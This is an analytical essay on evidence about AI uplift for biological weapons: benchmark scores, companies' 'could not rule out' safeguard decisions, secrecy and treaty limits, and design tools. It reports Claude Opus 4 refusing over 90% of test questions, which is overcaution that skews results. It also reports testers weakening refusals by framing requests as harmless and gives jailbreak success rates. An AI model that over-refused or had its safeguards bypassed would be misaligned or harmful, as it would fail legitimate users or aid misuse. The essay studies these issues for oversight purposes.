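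Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten all the virologists on the virology test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a score of 57.4%, higher than GPT-5.5's, but different organisations ran the tests, and a difference of a few points may come from how they ran them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so the spring scores may already be out of date.

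Refusals make some comparisons between models unreliable. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the human pathogen test, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the other 10 right, evaluators can report its accuracy as 7% or 70%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how the model would score if it answered every question, because the ones it answered may have been easier than the rest.

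Scores can still rise, though nobody knows by how much. In 2025, Anthropic described the virology test as saturated, meaning it could no longer measure much improvement, because models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was then only 43.8%, and the results from 2026 support them. But SecureBio has found questions on which several models consistently give answers that differ from the answer key. As models improve, some of their apparent errors may be errors in the key, and checking them will require experiments or more experts.

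SecureBio also had three scientists with doctorates spend about 22 hours talking to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one case, the model planned a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew about. It tended to discuss risky subjects in general terms and withhold practical details, although the scientists could sometimes weaken its refusals by making a request sound harmless. They concluded that this behaviour probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on the direction of their research. The scientists based this conclusion on their own judgement and did not test it by comparing what novices and specialists achieved with the model.

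## Developers' statements that they could not rule out dangerous capability

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards against misuse for biological weapons. None of the companies claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make such a weapon.

The *2026 International AI Safety Report* mentions developers' decisions to add safeguards at least six times, including in the list of key developments, the executive summary and the box at the start of the weapons section. What readers can learn from such a decision depends on how the company reached it, because the decision itself is not a measurement of danger.

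### From a test result to a decision

By late 2025, at least 12 AI companies had a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing how a company will test its most capable models and act on the results. Many of the promises are to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold.

Most companies describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" level in biology covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A few companies, including xAI and Magic, use benchmark scores instead. Companies also respond differently to the same label. OpenAI will release a "High" model with safeguards, whereas Meta's framework forbids releasing any model that Meta rates "High".

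Testers have to connect a phrase such as "meaningfully help a novice" to a test score, and every score has a margin of error. A company may also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold, because users may later draw more capability from the model than the testers did. Bengio and colleagues note that safety margins vary between companies.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it raises novices' marks on a harmless planning task by 30 points out of 100. Twenty novices use the model and the internet, and another twenty use only the internet. The first group averages 22 points more, with a 95% margin of error of 14 points. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 8 to 36 points, so the company cannot rule out an effect of 30 and adds the safeguards. Without other information, it would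 put the chance that the effect exceeds 30 at only about one in eight.

The table shows the result of the same invented trial with different numbers of people, if individual marks have a standard deviation of 22.

| People per group | Measured gain | Plausible range | Can the company rule out 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | −10 to 54 | No |
| 20 | 22 | 8 to 36 | No |
| 100 | 22 | 16 to 28 | Yes |

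With five people per group, even a model that gave no measured benefit would need safeguards, because its range would reach 32. With a safety margin of five points, the company would have to rule out an effect of 25, which even the largest trial could not do. A company may therefore be unable to rule out danger because its model did well, because its trial was small, or because its safety margin was wide.

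Real decisions are less mechanical, since companies combine many tests and use their judgement. The tests listed in *System card*, an online summary of the weapons section of Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4, include planning trials, expert red-teaming, virology questions and computational biology tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* gives the rule that the company applied to the results. It must strengthen its protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if it has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic may therefore have to strengthen protections without evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

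### The companies' own accounts

| Model | Decision | Did the company claim to have found the ability? | Whom the ability would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Rating of biological risk rose from "low" to "medium" | Yes | Experts planning to reproduce known threats |
| Claude Opus 4 | Release at AI Safety Level 3 | No, it had not determined this | People with a basic technical background |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking | Treated as "High" | No, it had no "definitive evidence" | Novices |
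| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Extra mitigations after an early-warning alert | Only that the model might have reached the alert threshold | People with few resources |

Bengio reported in the January 2025 edition that OpenAI had given its o1 models a higher risk rating. Unlike the other decisions, this one was based on a positive finding rather than precaution. OpenAI concluded that the models could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, which was in line with their high test scores. The rating is not evidence about novices, whom OpenAI had not tested.

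Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released at AI Safety Level 3, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 was released at Level 2. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level. In its planning trial, Opus 4 had come close to the company's limit for acceptable risk.

Anthropic also said that starting early allowed it to develop and refine the protections before it needed them, a reason unrelated to what Opus 4 could do. When it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had expected to reach this point soon. It might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

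The First Key Update correctly reported that Anthropic could neither establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold nor rule out that further testing would show it had. Box 2.2 of the 2026 edition, which describes the three companies' decisions, also reports this correctly. Neither passage mentions that Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections, or that it might withdraw them. These omissions make Anthropic's decision look more like a pure response to test results than it was.

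OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and that it was taking a "precautionary approach". OpenAI's *GPT-5* card gives the same explanation for gpt-5-thinking, one of several GPT-5 models.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the First Key Update that OpenAI had been unable to rule out that these models could assist novices. That goes slightly beyond OpenAI's explanation, because a company can lack definitive evidence of an ability without having tried to rule it out. But a company that had ruled it out would have little reason for the precaution. Box 2.2 is more exact because it quotes OpenAI and names GPT-5-Thinking rather than GPT-5 as a whole.

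Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google reviewed the model because of "exceptional differences" from earlier ones and found that it may have reached the alert threshold for "Uplift Level 1", which concerns significant help to people with few resources.

A model can reach an alert threshold, which serves as a warning, without reaching the level that Google calls critical. The Decoder blurs this distinction by writing that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold". In Box 2.2, Bengio and colleagues correctly describe the event as an early-warning alert, but they write that the model triggered it, omitting Google's "may".

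### Precaution, evidence or a reason for better management

The First Key Update calls the safeguards precautionary in its highlights, at the start of the chapter on risks and at the end of the section on biology. It also says Anthropic acted because of Opus 4's "improved capabilities" in this area. Both descriptions are fair, since a company can take precautions because a model has improved. But a reader could take the safeguards as proof that the model had become dangerous, when Anthropic acted because it did not know whether the model was dangerous.

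The Second Key Update instead used the decisions to explain why a review of safeguards was timely, citing them as an example of how advances in AI had "prompted more robust risk management".

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite the developers' decisions both to support the claim of heightened concern, in the list of key developments, and to illustrate if-then commitments, in the chapter on risk management. Box 2.2 gives the most neutral account, setting out each company's policy and decision in turn. In the risk management chapter, they also distinguish models that set off early-warning alerts from models whose developers could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold. The executive summary, the part most policymakers will read, omits this distinction.

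### What "could not rule out" supports

Taken literally, "could not rule out" is compatible with almost any probability that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI cautions that its tests give only a lower bound on what ChatGPT Agent can do, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more. Even a very poor score on such a test cannot strictly exclude a dangerous ability. The phrase is informative only if companies sometimes decide that a model is safely below the threshold.

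Developers do sometimes rule out a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need Level 3 protections, and that Opus 4 did not need Level 4. OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its "High" threshold even after further training intended to make them harmful. So when these companies say they are unsure about a model, they are not just repeating a standard disclaimer.

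A company's statement that it could not rule out dangerous capability is stronger evidence of danger if companies are rarely unsure about harmless models. Suppose one model in ten could help novices substantially, and a company is always unsure about such a model. If it is also unsure about half of the harmless ones, its statement raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 18%. If it is unsure about only one harmless model in ten, the chance rises to 53%. Companies have published too few of these decisions for outsiders to estimate how often they are unsure about harmless models.

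The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to an outside check. Access to Opus 4 and similar models did not raise novices' completion rate, which is evidence against a large effect on laboratory work. The result does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be unsure, because the threshold also covers help with obtaining and deploying a weapon.

The decision to add safeguards is also weak evidence of how likely the company thought the danger was. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. They are worth the money if the chance without them is above 0.2%, so a company would add them whether it considered an attack very unlikely or probable.

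The companies' statements support a narrower conclusion, that by mid-2025 Anthropic could no longer conclude from tests that its best model fell short of the threshold, as it had for Sonnet 3.7. This change in the evidence about AI models is not evidence that novices had become more likely to succeed.

### Reasons to take the statements as a warning

The companies know more about their models than anyone else does. Most outsiders have access only to the finished product, while the companies can test versions without safeguards, read all the answers and use results they never publish. For some of its tests of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals.

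Extra safeguards also cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic reports that its filters need more computing power and may occasionally block legitimate questions. A company that cared only about sales would rather have announced that its tests found nothing worrying.

Employees' comments suggest that the concern was sincere. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says the company's modelling suggests that someone might be able to synthesise a dangerous virus with the model's help. His statement is more alarming than Anthropic's written explanation, though TIME also reports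 that the company was not certain.

Three competing companies reached similar decisions within about three months. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent investigations would provide, because the companies use similar kinds of tests and could see each other's announcements.

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation that also works on biological threats, commends OpenAI for choosing the "High" classification without definitive evidence. This endorses caution as a policy but does not independently confirm that the model was dangerous.

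### Reasons to discount them

Each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. When Anthropic released Opus 4 at Level 3, its policy did not publicly define Level 4, yet the company announced that it had ruled out the need for Level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

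Bengio and colleagues also list Level 4 as not yet defined. Anthropic had described the dangers that would require Level 4 and tested Opus 4 against them, so its claim had some basis. But the company was assessing its own product against a standard it had not finished.

The thresholds are also hard to relate to actual danger. The Second Key Update found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its likely effect in the world. In these cases, a company's actions, such as delaying a release, may be the best guide to how much risk it accepts. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

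Outsiders can rarely check the result. According to the 2026 edition, there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and there are no standardised external audits. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safety claims, notes that the company did not state whether its "High" security controls were in place. It adds that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that they were.

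Companies also decide when to publish. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published its system card for Deep Research weeks late. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model and would publish a report. Until a company publishes its report, the lack of a warning is not evidence that the model is safe.

Even the published margins of error can mislead. OpenAI acknowledges that its method captures how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same problems, but not all the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. If a model always solved the same six of ten problems and failed the other four, this method would give a score of 60% with a margin of error of zero. A different set of ten problems could easily give 40% or 80%.

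A warning can also be good publicity, because it suggests that the product is powerful and the company responsible. Some of the press overstated the warning. For example, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says in the article itself only that the model "might" raise the risk.

Companies also have a motive to understate danger, since a clear finding of danger could delay a product. The phrase "could not rule out" suits both motives because it lets a company show concern and still release the model. These commercial incentives make the statements less reliable, but do not show whether the statements are too alarming or too mild.

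These objections are strongest when the statements are used as evidence of uplift. They weaken the narrower conclusion about the tests much less, because readers can accept that conclusion without accepting a company's threshold. They need only believe that the company's own results were no longer clearly reassuring, and a company has little reason to claim that falsely.

### What the asterisks correct

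All five references in Box 2.2 have the asterisk that marks company research, which shows that the whole account comes from the companies it describes.

The same asterisk marks everything a company publishes. OpenAI is the best possible source for its own decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High", but a much weaker source for how well the model did on tests that nobody else has repeated.

The asterisk can also disappear when one edition cites another. The Second Key Update cites only the First Key Update for the statement that three companies could not rule out misuse. The First Key Update has no asterisk because the British government published it. The company documents are cited, with asterisks, only after the next sentence. The companies' claim therefore looks as if it came from an independent source.

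The executive summary and the "key information" boxes have no references and therefore no asterisks. Readers of these parts learn that developers could not rule out the danger, but not that the developers are the only source for that claim. An asterisk also cannot show which results a company left out or whether outside testers took part.

### How well the safeguards hold

The precaution depends on the safeguards working. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic aims to stop extended help with making a weapon, not to withhold every isolated fact. It expects people to find new ways around the system and plans to respond quickly when they do.

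In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The ten-attempt figure comes from developers' reports on prompt injection attacks, which people use for many purposes, so it does not measure how often someone obtains useful information about a biological weapon.

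Attacks on safeguards have succeeded less often over time, and the 2026 edition describes filters on questions and answers as very effective at reducing misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. Companies increasingly combine several safeguards. If three safeguards each independently stopped 90% of harmful requests, only one harmful request in 1,000 would get through. But safeguards may share weaknesses, and researchers have broken through several layers with attacks designed for each one. Bengio and colleagues note in the section on weapons that many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested.

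Filters also cannot protect a stolen model, so Anthropic's Level 3 security measures limit how fast data can leave its systems. At one gigabyte an hour, for example, a thief would need about six weeks to copy a model of 1,000 gigabytes. Anthropic designed these measures mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, though they knew of no confirmed theft of a model as of December 2025.

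Open-weight models are much harder to protect. Users can run them without supervision and retrain them to remove safeguards, and developers cannot recall downloaded copies. One proposed defence, "unlearning", trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. According to the Second Key Update, researchers have reversed it by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples.

Removing dangerous material from the data before training looks more promising. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this method resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. But it may also remove knowledge useful in medicine and research.

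Bengio and colleagues also warn against judging each open release only by how much danger it adds to what is already available. If ten successive models each increased the risk by 5%, the total increase would be 63%.

### Google's later reports

Google has continued to revise the framework it uses to judge its models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, lists versions from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. Google therefore assessed Deep Think before the September revision and Gemini 3 Pro after it, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

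Google DeepMind published the card for its next model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), in February. According to a passage on cyberattacks reproduced by ConductAtlas, which monitors changes in companies' documents, the model had reached the alert threshold in that field but not the critical level. This shows how little an alert alone establishes, although the danger is different from Deep Think's.

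## Secrecy, treaties and evidence that cannot be published

Companies keep some evidence about AI and weapons to themselves, governments classify what they know about weapons programmes, and researchers hold back some findings because they could help an attacker. The law also restricts which experiments researchers can run. The International AI Safety Report can do little more than point out these gaps in the evidence.

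The editions mention four limits on the evidence, sometimes in the same paragraph. Each leaves a different claim untested.

| Limit | What the public lacks | Claim left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Government secrecy | Intelligence about who wants these weapons and what is stopping them | AI helps with the problem that holds real attackers back |
| Developers' secrecy | Test questions, test conditions and some results | A model's score reflects help that someone could use |
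| Treaties and national law | Experiments with dangerous agents | Help with a harmless task carries over to a dangerous one |
| Information hazards | True findings that could cause harm if shared | AI helps with a particular dangerous step, and not just with biology in general |

Trials can show that AI helps people write plans, but only evidence about actual attackers can show whether they fail for lack of good plans. Suppose an intelligence agency knew of five groups that had tried to make a biological weapon. An AI model that improves planning would be less worrying if all five had failed to obtain materials than if they had all given up at the planning stage.

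Companies have good reasons to withhold test questions, since publishing them could help an attacker and would let later models learn the answers. They may also want to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies, and either way they have trouble judging the tests. For example, OpenAI did not disclose the details of its o1 tests, so Bengio could not judge how realistic they were.

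Information hazards make it hard to publish specific findings. A study might find that AI is useless for nine steps of a dangerous process and very useful for the tenth. Both governments and attackers would want to know that. Public reviews therefore describe AI's help in general terms, and readers cannot check whether the description is true of the step that matters.

Legal limits differ from the others because they can prevent an experiment from being run, so even officials with security clearance don't know the result. When a government classifies a report or a company withholds a score, somebody knows the answer and could decide to share it.

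### From too little research to Box 2.3

In May 2024 Bengio attributed the uncertainty about near-term advances to "insufficient publicly available research". The word "publicly" allows for private research, but the section on biology discusses neither classified evidence nor treaties, so a reader would conclude that more studies were needed.

The January 2025 edition lists secrecy and bans on testing in its box of key information. Bengio wrote there that evidence about malicious actors and their "technical bottlenecks" stays confidential, as do safety assessments of AI, and that testing "is often prohibited". The body of the section makes a weaker legal claim, that treaty commitments "may" constrain research on more dangerous pathogens and are "likely" to constrain direct assessments of whether design tools could help produce toxin weapons. Bengio also cited a non-legal obstacle to testing,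 the risk that a modified pathogen could escape.

The same box says policymakers need to "integrate classified threat research". This comes close to a recommendation, though the report's terms rule out recommending policy. A minister in a country with a large intelligence service can act on it by asking for a briefing, but officials in smaller countries may have much less to ask for, and academics and journalists have no access to this research.

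In 2026, Bengio and colleagues moved the subject to Box 2.3, inside the section. They wrote that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish the results, "may risk inadvertently violating" treaties or national security laws, and that the problem is greatest for uplift studies. This wording is more careful than "often prohibited" and fits better with the planning trials that several organisations had published by then. They also wrote that researchers use proxy tasks because of these legal problems and information hazards, and that data on how states use AI is often classified.

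The key information in the 2026 edition does not mention secrecy, so someone who reads only that far will not learn that some of the missing evidence exists but is secret.

### What the treaties forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

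The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against toxic chemicals, and the type and amount fit that purpose. It also set up an international body to inspect sites, and the biological treaty has no such body.

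Under both treaties, legality therefore depends heavily on purpose. A vaccine laboratory can lawfully keep a dangerous virus that would be illegal for someone planning an attack to keep. Neither treaty mentions AI or uplift studies.

Treaties bind governments, so a private researcher cannot violate either one. But both require their members to take national measures against the activities they ban, and the researcher's legal risk comes from the resulting laws. In Britain, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 repeats the Biological Weapons Convention's test of peaceful purpose and allows a life sentence. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 this has expressly covered academic research.

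How close a study comes to breaking such laws depends on what the participants do. When a model answers exam questions, nobody makes or acquires anything. A trial in which people write plans for a weapon comes closer, because a prosecutor could describe a plan as a step towards developing one. But the trial's purpose is protective and it produces no agent. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic ran such trials and published the results. Hong and colleagues used only harmless materials in their laboratory trial.

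The treaties alone might not prohibit a trial in which novices tried to make a real biological or chemical agent, because they allow defensive research. But national licensing and safety rules would normally keep beginners away from dangerous agents, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve the study.

Together with national laws, the treaties help to rule out the most realistic kind of uplift study and make researchers cautious about kinds that are probably lawful, although they do not bar uplift studies as such. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids its members to assist "anyone", "in any way", in doing what it bans. That wording could worry a team that wants to give people an unrestricted model and ask them for a plan. Because the penalties are so severe, a researcher who is 98% sure that a study is legal may still decide against it, and a university's lawyers may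 be more cautious than the researcher. A government could reduce this caution by stating in advance which kinds of study it considers lawful.

### What a yoghurt culture can show

Box 2.3 mentions culturing low-risk bacteria as one proxy task. Suppose a trial asks beginners to grow a pure culture of a bacterium used in yoghurt, and 50% succeed with the internet alone, while 70% succeed with the internet and a model.

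A trial in which beginners grow a harmless bacterium with a model's help would be informative. The task takes care, cleanliness and the ability to follow instructions, and a model that helps beginners with these will probably help them with other laboratory work. But the trial cannot show how they would do on anything the harmless task leaves out.

Suppose the dangerous task requires everything in the harmless one, plus further work at which only 1% of beginners succeed. The table shows three possibilities, all compatible with the yoghurt result.

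| Model's effect on the further work | Success with internet alone | Success with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Doubles success | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.8 |
| Halves success through bad advice | 0.5% | 0.35% | 0.7 |

If the model has no effect on the further work that the trial left out, the ratio is the same as in the yoghurt trial, but the gain falls from 20 percentage points to 0.2. The 20-point gain is therefore not a sound estimate for the dangerous task. The ratio is a better guide, but only if that assumption holds.

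The comparison group may also perform differently. Instructions for growing a yoghurt culture are easy to find, so people without AI do fairly well and the model can help less. On a poorly documented task, people with only the internet would do worse, but the model might too, since it learned from much of the same material.

A model's help can be harder to detect when people try a task repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with it, AI doubles the success rate among people who try once. After ten independent attempts, 89% of people without AI and 99% of people with it have succeeded, so the model appears to make little difference. Someone handling a dangerous agent might not get ten attempts, because a mistake could injure them or attract attention. Repeated attempts cannot explain the main result of the trial by Hong and colleagues, where few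 people in either group finished even after eight weeks.

A model will readily discuss yoghurt but may refuse to discuss a pathogen, so a trial that uses a model with its normal safeguards could overstate the help an attacker would get. A trial could also understate that help, because a student can ask a supervisor for advice, while an attacker who asks around risks exposure and may therefore find a model more useful.

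Researchers could learn more by using several harmless tasks of varying difficulty. Scientists who lawfully work with dangerous agents could judge how closely each task resembles their own work. If a model gave similar help on ten varied tasks, researchers would have more reason to expect the same on an eleventh, though they still could not confirm it directly.

### Which way missing evidence pulls

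Missing evidence biases a review if the reason it is missing is related to what it shows. People withhold findings because they are dangerous, and a finding that AI is useless for making weapons is rarely dangerous. Suppose 8 of 20 studies find that AI substantially helps people make weapons. If researchers withhold 4 of those 8, readers will see substantial help in 4 of the 16 published studies, or 25%, when the true figure is 40%.

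Secrecy has hidden alarming facts about biological weapons before. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Western governments learned much of what they know about its scale from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989.

But secrecy can also protect weak claims. If an official or a company cites alarming private evidence, outsiders cannot check how many people took part in a study or whether it had a comparison group. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In 2005, a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported that the claim had rested largely on one informant, who had made it up. Outsiders had little chance of discovering this while his account was secret.

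The published evidence can also be too alarming for more ordinary reasons. Researchers often leave null results unpublished because they seem uninteresting. A company that has added safeguards has reason to publicise the test that justified them.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk. Their reason was that evaluators test tools separately, not that evidence is secret. Their judgement is fair for the evidence as a whole, but it does not mean that the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

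Withholding hazardous information probably makes the published record too reassuring, because the findings left out are the dangerous ones. Classified evidence could raise or lower estimates of the risk, since intelligence might reveal an ambitious group or show that most groups fail for reasons unrelated to AI. An organisation introduces less bias if it decides what to withhold before it sees any results, because its decision cannot depend on what it finds.

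### What a government tester published

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is an example of partial disclosure. The institute, part of the British government, had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Before the report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. According to the UK government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the findings also inform the institute's work with national security partners and other countries.

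The institute published several expert scores, which make its comparisons easier to interpret. On a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts averaged 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. The best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on these questions. As on the virology test, the relative gains look larger because the expert scores are modest.

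In late 2024, models also began to write laboratory instructions that passed the institute's feasibility test. AI graders scored the instructions out of 10, and a score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. The institute then checked a selection in a laboratory. Models did less well at a multi-step DNA design task, where they could find the pieces but struggled to complete the design.

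In the most informative test of uplift, the AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. The actual increase in successes depends on how often people succeed without AI.

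| Success with internet alone | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 |

The institute gave neither group's success rate, so readers cannot tell which row is closest. If the interval is a standard 95% one from a simple comparison of two groups, the institute must have scored at least about 260 independent sets of instructions. That would be much more evidence than Anthropic had from its groups of 8 to 10 people, although there could be fewer participants than sets if each person wrote several.

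This is good evidence that AI helps non-experts with written laboratory instructions. It agrees with Anthropic's planning trial and comes from an organisation that does not sell AI models. It does not show that the same people could carry out the instructions.

The institute's statement about laboratory work is much vaguer. The institute says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate, number of participants or comparison with people who had only the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some novices without AI also succeeded at laboratory tasks, so the statement could be true even if the model provided no uplift. The model may have helped those who used it more, or more determined people may have both asked more questions and worked harder. The institute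 hopes to publish more of these results.

The institute also withheld the names of the models and the details of its high-risk tasks. Keeping the tasks secret obviously serves security. Naming the models would let outsiders check whether a result applies to a model they can use, but the institute wanted to show trends rather than compare companies. Its reason for leaving out success rates and sample sizes is less clear, since an attacker would learn very little from them.

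Its results on safeguards are a better model for disclosure because they show how much harder an attack became without revealing how to do it. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later.

The institute also employs some of the staff who run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Its results came out on 18 December 2025, after the 2026 edition's cutoff for evidence. The edition's writers therefore relied on Anthropic's small trial while the institute probably already had a larger one on a related question. The rule against unpublished evidence prevents secret results from shaping the text without readers' knowledge, but it can also exclude relevant findings that some of the people working on the report already know.

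If a later edition cites the institute's results, nothing beside the reference would show that the source and part of the secretariat belong to the same organisation, because the report uses the asterisk only for research by AI companies.

### Confidential review and controlled disclosure

Bengio and colleagues cite two proposals that aim to make companies' reporting more consistent. A 2025 brief by the Frontier Model Forum covers "reporting tiers" for tests of AI and biology, which match the amount of detail to the audience. STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A shared standard would make omissions easier to notice, because readers would know what a complete account should contain.

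Sharing details with only a limited group is hard. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that two scientific papers on modified bird flu viruses leave out some details. Nobody had a working system for passing the missing parts to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March 2012 the board reversed its position and supported publishing revised versions.

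A few specialists with security clearance could compare the International AI Safety Report's draft section on biological and chemical weapons with classified evidence. They would publish only whether the section was seriously misleading and, if so, in which direction. This would help readers without showing them any secrets. But specialists cleared by one government would see only what that government knew and chose to show them. China and the United States, which both agreed to support the project, are each unlikely to accept a verdict based on the other's intelligence.

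Confidential checks on companies would be easier to arrange, because outside testers such as the UK institute already see some models before release. A company could show a tester its full results and publish a summary, which the tester could confirm was fair. Research teams could also state the number of participants, the main outcome and the details they will withhold before a trial begins. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance. If a team later withheld something it had promised to publish, readers would at least know that it had changed its plan after the trial began.

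## Biological design tools and automated laboratories

Biological AI tools, as well as chatbots, could matter for biological weapons. These tools are models that learn from biological data, such as protein and gene sequences. Scientists use them to produce predictions or designs that they can then test.

Some biological AI tools predict the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow, so scientists use models such as AlphaFold to estimate it from the sequence of amino acids. With design tools, the user specifies a job, such as attaching to a particular molecule in the body, and the model proposes proteins that might do it. Genome models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can write new DNA sequences.

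The output of these tools usually means little to a layperson. The user has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer is plausible, and have a laboratory to make and test it. The editions therefore mostly describe the tools as increasing what experts can do. In the interim edition, Bengio discussed them under the heading "Increasing the ceiling of capabilities". Sandbrink (2023) had similarly argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models might lower the barriers to misuse, while design tools might make the worst possible attack worse. Sandbrink also warned that combining them could enable many people to carry out that more harmful attack.

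### How much the wider definition explains

The definition of general-purpose AI changed less between the first two editions than their sections on biology suggest. In the introduction to the interim edition, Bengio already counted AI that performs many tasks within one field, such as structural biology, as general-purpose, and the chapter on capabilities lists AlphaFold 3 as an example. The main change came in January 2025, when the section on weapons began to apply this definition to AlphaFold and to ESM3, a model that handles protein sequence, structure and function together.

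The label is still debatable. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls biological tools "narrow but highly capable". Both descriptions are defensible, because a model can do many things with proteins but nothing else.

The choice of label affects the January 2025 headline about "growing evidence" of lower barriers. The supporting chart shows progress on 11 tests. Six test language models, four test AlphaFold 3's predictions of how proteins bind to other molecules, and one tests a specialised tool's predictions of viral mutations. Without the biological models, the chart would still show six tests, including the one with the steepest rise, which covers questions about releasing a weapon.

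The claim about novices hardly depends on the wider definition, because Bengio wrote that many of the design tools were too complex for novices. The claim about experts partly depends on it, but OpenAI's finding that o1 could help experts with planning would have supported that claim without the wider definition.

The biological results were also less new than the word "growing" implies. Bengio listed AlphaFold 3 among models published since the interim edition, but that edition had already mentioned it. The paper on the mutation tool, EVEscape, came out in 2023. ESM3 and AlphaProteo, a protein design tool from Google DeepMind, are better examples of progress after May 2024.

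The same section also classifies EVEscape in two ways. The chart's caption says it is not general-purpose, but the text cites it as an example of what "general-purpose AI" can do, reasoning that it draws on a broader model. Many specialised tools would qualify as general-purpose on that reasoning. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that about one in five was adapted from an existing model.

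### Stronger binding and better forecasts
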